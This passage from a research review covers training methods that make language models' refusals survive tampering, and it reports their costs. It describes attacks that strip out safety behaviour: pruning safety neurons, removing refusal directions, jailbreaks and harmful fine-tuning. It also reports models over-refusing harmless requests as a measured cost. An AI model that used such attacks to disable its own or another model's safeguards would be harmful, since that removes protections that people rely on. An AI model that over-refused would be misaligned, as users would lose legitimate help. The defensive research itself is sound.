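Dashtbani and Dmitrienko included this control. Their method, Addition by Subtraction, has four steps:

1. The same pruning search that they use in their tests runs for five rounds, removing 1% of the neurons each time. This gives five groups of safety neurons.
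2. The researchers restore these neurons but freeze their weights, so that training cannot change them.
3. They remove the most important fifth and begin preference training. Every 200 steps they remove another fifth, so all the identified neurons are gone by step 800.
4. When training ends, they put all the removed neurons back with their original weights.

The finished model should then have both its old refusal mechanism and a new one trained to work without it. This is a more direct way to train redundancy than dropout. Removing the neurons gradually lets the model still refuse fairly well early on, so it does not have to relearn refusal from scratch.

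The preference training uses pairs of answers, a preferred one *y*₊, such as a refusal, and a rejected one *y*₋. It minimizes

*L* = −log σ(β · [log(*P*(*y*₊)/*P*₀(*y*₊)) − log(*P*(*y*₋)/*P*₀(*y*₋))])

where *P* is the probability under the model in training, *P*₀ the probability under a frozen reference copy, β a constant and σ the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the two models agree and *L* is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, the term in square brackets becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.1, *L* falls to 0.626.

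Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested variants of the method on Gemma 2 2B by running the five-round search again on each finished model. The table gives each model's cumulative harm score, from 0 to 1, and how many of 100 harmless requests with alarming words it refused before the search.

| Training | Harm score after renewed pruning | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 2% |
| Preference training, no neurons removed | 0.52 | 7% |
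| Random neurons removed in stages | 0.50 | 6% |
| All safety neurons removed at the start | 0.38 | 3% |
| All removed at the start, then restored in stages | 0.31 | 3% |
| Full method | 0.23 | 4% |

Preference training alone accounts for 0.19 of the 0.48 reduction, or 40%. Removing random neurons adds almost nothing, whereas removing the safety neurons adds 0.27. The choice of neurons therefore matters, at least in this model. The order of removal is less certain to matter, because training the full method for four epochs instead of two raised the score to 0.32, about as much as removing the neurons in the opposite order did. (The text of the paper says that the first two controls refused fewer harmless requests than the full method, but its table shows more.)

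They also trained three other models, the largest with eight billion weights. The table shows harm scores for pruning and for removing a refusal direction, an attack the training did not include.

| Model | Original, 5 rounds of pruning | Trained, 5 rounds | Trained, 15 rounds | Original, direction removed | Trained, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
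| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

After 15 rounds of pruning, the trained models still gave much less harmful answers than the original models did after five. Training protected less consistently against a second pruning attack, which picks neurons with a simple classifier. It lowered the attack's score from 0.84 to 0.03 in Llama 3 8B but only from 0.89 to 0.44 in Qwen3 4B. Training also reduced average compliance with harmful requests reworded in ten ways by 20 to 42 points, although it used no such rewording.

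A defense that works against one pruning attack may not work against another. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also tested Circuit Breaker, an earlier defense that trains a model to divert its activations when they begin to lead toward a harmful answer. In Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breaker lowered the harm score from 0.81 to 0.16 under the first pruning attack, but only from 0.84 to 0.79 under the second.

The threat model excludes fine-tuning. This is a large gap, because anyone who can prune a model's neurons can also train it, and fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to remove half of Llama 2's refusals. The new mechanism was trained in about a thousand steps and may be no harder to train away than the old one.

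### How much plain safety training achieves

A stronger control comes from Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, who combine targeted removal with dropout. They score each neuron by estimating how much a refusal would lose in probability if the neuron's activation *a* went to zero. The estimate uses the slope of the training error *L*:

change in error ≈ −*a* · (∂*L*/∂*a*)

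If *a* is 2 and the slope is −0.3, switching the neuron off should raise the error by about 0.6, so the neuron supports refusal. If the slope is +0.3, the error should fall, and the neuron scores zero. The method keeps the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons off throughout training and randomly drops 15% of the rest, so that refusal does not come to depend on another small group. It turns all the neurons back on after training.

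The original Qwen2.5-7B answered 279 of 313 harmful requests, or 89%, under the strongest of the three main pruning attacks. After training with the full method, it answered 9, or 3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, targeted removal alone and dropout alone each resulted in between 21 and 38 harmful answers. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore achieved at least 89% of the reduction, and damage during training contributed the rest.

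Ordinary safety training does not always help this much. In the same test, a version with standard preference-based safety training still answered 245 requests. In Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's Gemma model, preference training without removal also left most of the vulnerability in place. The data and the type of training evidently matter, so a method that damages the model needs a control trained on the same examples. Without one, attention-head dropout could account for most of the improvement or only a small part of it.

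Xie and colleagues also pruned the trained Qwen model's most important refusal neurons, then searched again and pruned the next set. The model still refused after both rounds, and different neurons became important each time. We would expect this pattern if the model had backups, but a widely distributed signal could also stay above its threshold after two rounds of pruning.

The same model failed when the researchers instead removed a refusal direction from its activations. It answered 289 of the 313 requests, compared with 299 for the original. The model may have many refusal neurons, but they apparently still act through a shared direction, so removing that direction is a common-cause failure. Llama 3.2 3B did much better after the same training, answering 17 requests instead of 133. In LLaVA-1.5, the method barely helped against unsafe images. Pruned copies answered 231 requests with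 the training and 243 without it.

Training can also adapt as the neurons responsible for refusal change. *NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a method that identifies the most important neurons again at regular intervals during training and suppresses the current set. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found that searching once at the start was enough against the attacks they tried.

### Removing one refusal direction after another

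Other methods damage directions in the activations. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which trains a model to refuse while removing its refusal direction at random. It also makes the model continue from the opening words of a compliant answer. The model learns too little from the damage if the probability of removal is too low, and refuses many harmless requests if that probability is too high. In Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's tests on Llama 3 8B, DeepRefusal lowered the harm score after direction removal from 0.75 to 0.07.

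Because DeepRefusal removes only one direction, a model could in principle satisfy the training by moving refusal to a second direction, which would then become the weak point. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to prevent this by training in ten rounds. In each round, they search for a direction that currently controls refusal, then train the model to refuse harmful requests with every direction found so far removed at all layers and tokens. On harmless requests, they remove nothing and train the model to keep its predictions close to the original model's.

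Removing several directions takes some care if they overlap. Suppose that an activation is (5, 2, 4) and the two directions are *r*₁ = (1, 0, 0) and *r*₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting the amount of each in turn, both measured from the original activation, gives (−2.76, −1.68, 4), which still contains some of both. Coalson and Hong first replace the directions with perpendicular ones that cover the same space, here (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If these are the columns of a matrix **Q**, the activation *x* becomes

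*x*′ = *x* − **QQ**ᵀ*x*

which is (0, 0, 4). Nothing remains along either original direction, so the model has to base its refusal on the third number.

In Llama 3 8B, Coalson and Hong compared the full method with a control that removed only the newest direction in each round. When they removed all ten directions from the trained models, the harmful-response rate rose from 0% to 1% with the full method and from 0% to 97% with the control. The control's rate rose steadily as they removed more directions, as it would if the model combined signals from all of them. The comparison shows that training with many removals does not create backups unless the earlier directions stay removed in later rounds.

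The full method provides the best evidence so far of trained redundancy. With the ten directions removed, some other mechanism is enough to produce almost all refusals. Adding individual directions to activations on harmless requests also caused refusals, and three of the ten each reduced compliance to below 10%. This does not show that each direction could sustain refusals of harmful requests alone. The removal test favors the method because the model had learned to refuse with these same directions removed. Removing directions found by a new search of the finished model is a harder test.

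The last five directions were almost inactive on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds encouraged a mechanism that no single direction captures. Jailbreaks weakened each of the first five directions by 10% to 58%. Two attacks weakened the first two directions by more than half and the next three by 25% to 45%. Some protection remained, but because the directions weakened together, their failures are likely to be correlated.

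### When damage becomes a signal to refuse

Attention-head dropout and the method from Coalson and Hong both damage the model only while it processes harmful requests, so training always pairs damage with a refusal. A model could therefore learn to refuse any request when its activations look damaged. It would then do very well in a lesion experiment that uses only harmful requests. The usual test for excessive refusals would not reveal the problem, because researchers run it on the intact model.

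*Mask2Shield* (2026) describes a method with the same asymmetry. It removes safety-related neurons for harmful requests but leaves the model intact for harmless ones. Xie and colleagues apply the same damage to both kinds of example. When they gave their pruned models harmless requests, Qwen2.5-7B answered all of them and Llama 3.2 3B answered 95%. A general tendency to refuse under damage therefore doesn't explain the results, at least for these two models.

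A model that refuses every request after damage could be acceptable as a safety measure. Coalson and Hong take the term "fail-closed" from conventional systems that deny access when part of the system fails, such as an electronic lock that stays shut in a power cut. But a model that fails this way would have no backup for recognizing harm, and a company that damaged it slightly by compressing it might find it useless. Testing damaged models on both harmful and harmless requests would distinguish blanket refusal from redundancy.

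### Training for flatness

None of these methods aims mainly at small changes spread over all the weights. *Aligned but Fragile* does, with a technique called zeroth-order refinement. Ordinary training calculates the slope of the error at the model's current weights. Zeroth-order training estimates it by moving the weights a short distance in a random direction *v*, then the same distance the opposite way, and comparing the errors:

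*g* = *v* · (*f*(θ + β*v*) − *f*(θ − β*v*)) / (2β)

Here *f* is the error on safety examples and β sets the distance. The weights then move against *g*. On average, this reduces the error around the current weights instead of at a single point, which should make the model flatter.

A model with one weight shows the difference. Suppose the error is 0 when the weight is between −3 and 1, and 1 everywhere else. At a weight of 0.5 the slope is zero, so ordinary training leaves the weight there, only 0.5 from the upper edge of the zero-error range. With β and *v* both equal to 1, the zeroth-order method tests weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and finds errors of 1 and 0, so *g* is 0.5. Subtracting *g* from the weight moves it to 0, twice as far from that edge.

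The researchers gave Llama 3 8B ordinary safety training for 100 steps, then ten zeroth-order steps. The zeroth-order steps changed every layer in one version, and in another only the four layers where noise or rounding had weakened safe behavior most. The table shows the rates of harmful responses, as classified by Llama Guard 3.

| Damage | Original | After safety training | After refinement, all layers | After refinement, four layers |
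|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 18.3% | 8.3% | 5.7% | 7.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 37.0% | 25.0% | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| Weight noise 2 | 22.3% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| Activation noise 0.10 | 37.3% | 26.0% | 25.1% | 23.7% |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement. Refining all layers made no difference under weight noise of 2 according to any of the three judges, even though the method trains against random weight changes. Ten steps along random directions can hardly change a model with eight billion weights, and they altered its perplexity by only 0.0002.

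The larger gains after quantization are hard to interpret. A tiny change can make a weight round up instead of down, and Kaya found that different patterns of rounding error can make refusals more or less frequent. For example, after refinement of four layers chosen by their Wanda scores, the model with 4-bit weights answered 12.0% of harmful requests, more than without refinement. The researchers also compared refinement with ten more steps of ordinary training, and refinement gave a lower average harmful-response rate. Repeating that comparison with several random seeds would show whether the advantage is reliable.

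They also prove that one zeroth-order step can reduce the expected loss of safe behavior under noise. The proof assumes that ordinary training has reached a point where the slope is exactly zero and that the step is small enough. Under these assumptions, the reduction is guaranteed but may be small.

### Longer refusals, recovery and earlier safety training

Some developers change what the model learns to write, without damaging the model. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) notes that ordinary refusals are short and alike, which may concentrate their signal in one direction. ("Abliteration" is a common name for removing a refusal direction.) Its training examples respond to harmful requests with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a brief ethical reason. Harmless examples from Alpaca bring the total to 10,000.

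All three models in the table refused every harmful request when intact.

| Model | Refusals after removal | Knowledge score, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.7% | 46.4%, 41.8% | 16.7, 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.9% | 65.0%, 64.5% | 23.7, 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 96.7% | 59.6%, 54.4% | 26.7, 49.5 |

Removing the direction now lowers the knowledge scores of two of the models by about five points, which suggests that refusal has become more entangled with other abilities. That fits distribution better than redundancy. A simpler explanation may be that the direction was calculated from the wrong tokens. Researchers usually calculate a refusal direction from activations at the end of the request, but when a model begins with a neutral overview, whether it refuses might be determined only later. Calculating the direction from later tokens would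 test this.

Ordinary safety training also affects mainly the opening of a reply. As Huang and colleagues explain, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) called this "shallow alignment" and proposed deepening it by adding recovery examples to the training data. In these examples, a harmful answer has already begun, and the model learns to break off and refuse. This teaches it to refuse at more points in an answer, so a later refusal can make up for an earlier failure to refuse. But if the same heads or directions produce both the early and later refusals, one lesion could still disable them all.

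Coalson and Hong trained five models on recovery examples to compare with their own method. In Llama 3 8B, the average success rate of six jailbreaks fell from 10.9% to 2.2%, but in Gemma 2 9B it fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%. Their own method lowered the rate to 0.5% in Llama and 4.6% in Gemma.

Another approach puts safety data into pretraining, so that the model learns safe behavior early. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* tests whether this helps against direction removal. It compares a series of training checkpoints of SmolLM2-1.7B with common open models, for a total of 20 systems. Each system receives 100 harmful and harmless requests before and after the removal. Several judges score the answers, because the choice of judge can affect the outcome.

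### Tamper-resistant training and its re-evaluation

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make an open model hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes, an attack that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude. One method is to simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights so that such fine-tuning has less effect. If this succeeds, the model has a form of flatness in the directions that harmful training would take, though it may have no backups.

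Later tests have weakened the case for these defenses. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out that a pretrained model already has much harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only need to stop it from refusing. The defenses assume that the attacker has to teach the model something new. On three sets of harmful requests, simple, well-known attacks without fine-tuning raised the harmful-response rates of protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Kuo and colleagues propose also training models to withstand direction removal.

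The defenses are also hard to compare. According to *TamperBench* (2026), researchers have proposed dozens of them but tested them with different attacks, assumptions and measures, which amounts to "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". The paper provides a common set of nine attacks, including fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless data, and applies them to 21 open models, some of which have defenses.

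These tests suggest that each defense protects best against the kind of damage it was designed for. Tamper-resistant models can fail without any fine-tuning, and a model that survives the loss of its most important neurons can fail when it loses one direction. A claim that a model's refusals are hard to remove therefore needs tests with kinds of damage that the model's training did not include.

### Costs

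Excessive refusal is the most common drawback. Coalson and Hong gave five models 50 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table shows the share each model refused.

| Model | Original | Recovery examples | DeepRefusal | Coalson and Hong's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 70% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 74% | 30% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2% | 60% | 66% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 24% |
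| Qwen2.5 14B | 6% | 2% | 28% | 4% |

Their method had little downside in three models, but it made Llama 2 and Gemma 2 9B refuse about a quarter more of these requests. Developers can reduce such refusals by giving harmless examples more weight in training. In Gemma 2 2B, increasing that weight from 0 to 2 raised compliance with harmless requests from 41% to 95%, while the average success rate of four jailbreaks rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

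These figures may understate how often the models would refuse requests in everyday use. Coalson and Hong trained on 200 other requests from XSTest, the collection they tested on, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained on 150 of its requests before testing on the remaining 100. Such training can teach a model to recognize the style of the test. DeepRefusal refused 48% of Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's test requests even though its training also included requests from XSTest. Huang and colleagues tested on a collection they had not used in training, so their finding of little change is stronger evidence about everyday use.

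Training for redundancy mostly causes small losses of ordinary ability. Addition by Subtraction lowered scores by at most 3.7 points on any of five tests and raised truthfulness scores by 9 to 14 points. Training on recovery examples did more harm, reducing Gemma 2 2B's average on six ordinary tasks from 61% to 46%. None of these scores measures how well a model works after it loses its main refusal mechanism and relies on a backup.

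These methods need a modest amount of computing for models of this size. Xie and colleagues needed less than two minutes to find the neurons and about 15 minutes to train, with 61 gigabytes of memory. Zeroth-order refinement added 13% to the time for safety training and used a third as much memory. Preference training takes more memory because it keeps a second copy of the model as a reference. Coalson and Hong's method repeats its search and training ten times, with about 10,000 examples in each round, but they found little further protection after the seventh round in Gemma 2 2B. All of these methods leave the model the same size, so running it takes no more computing than before.
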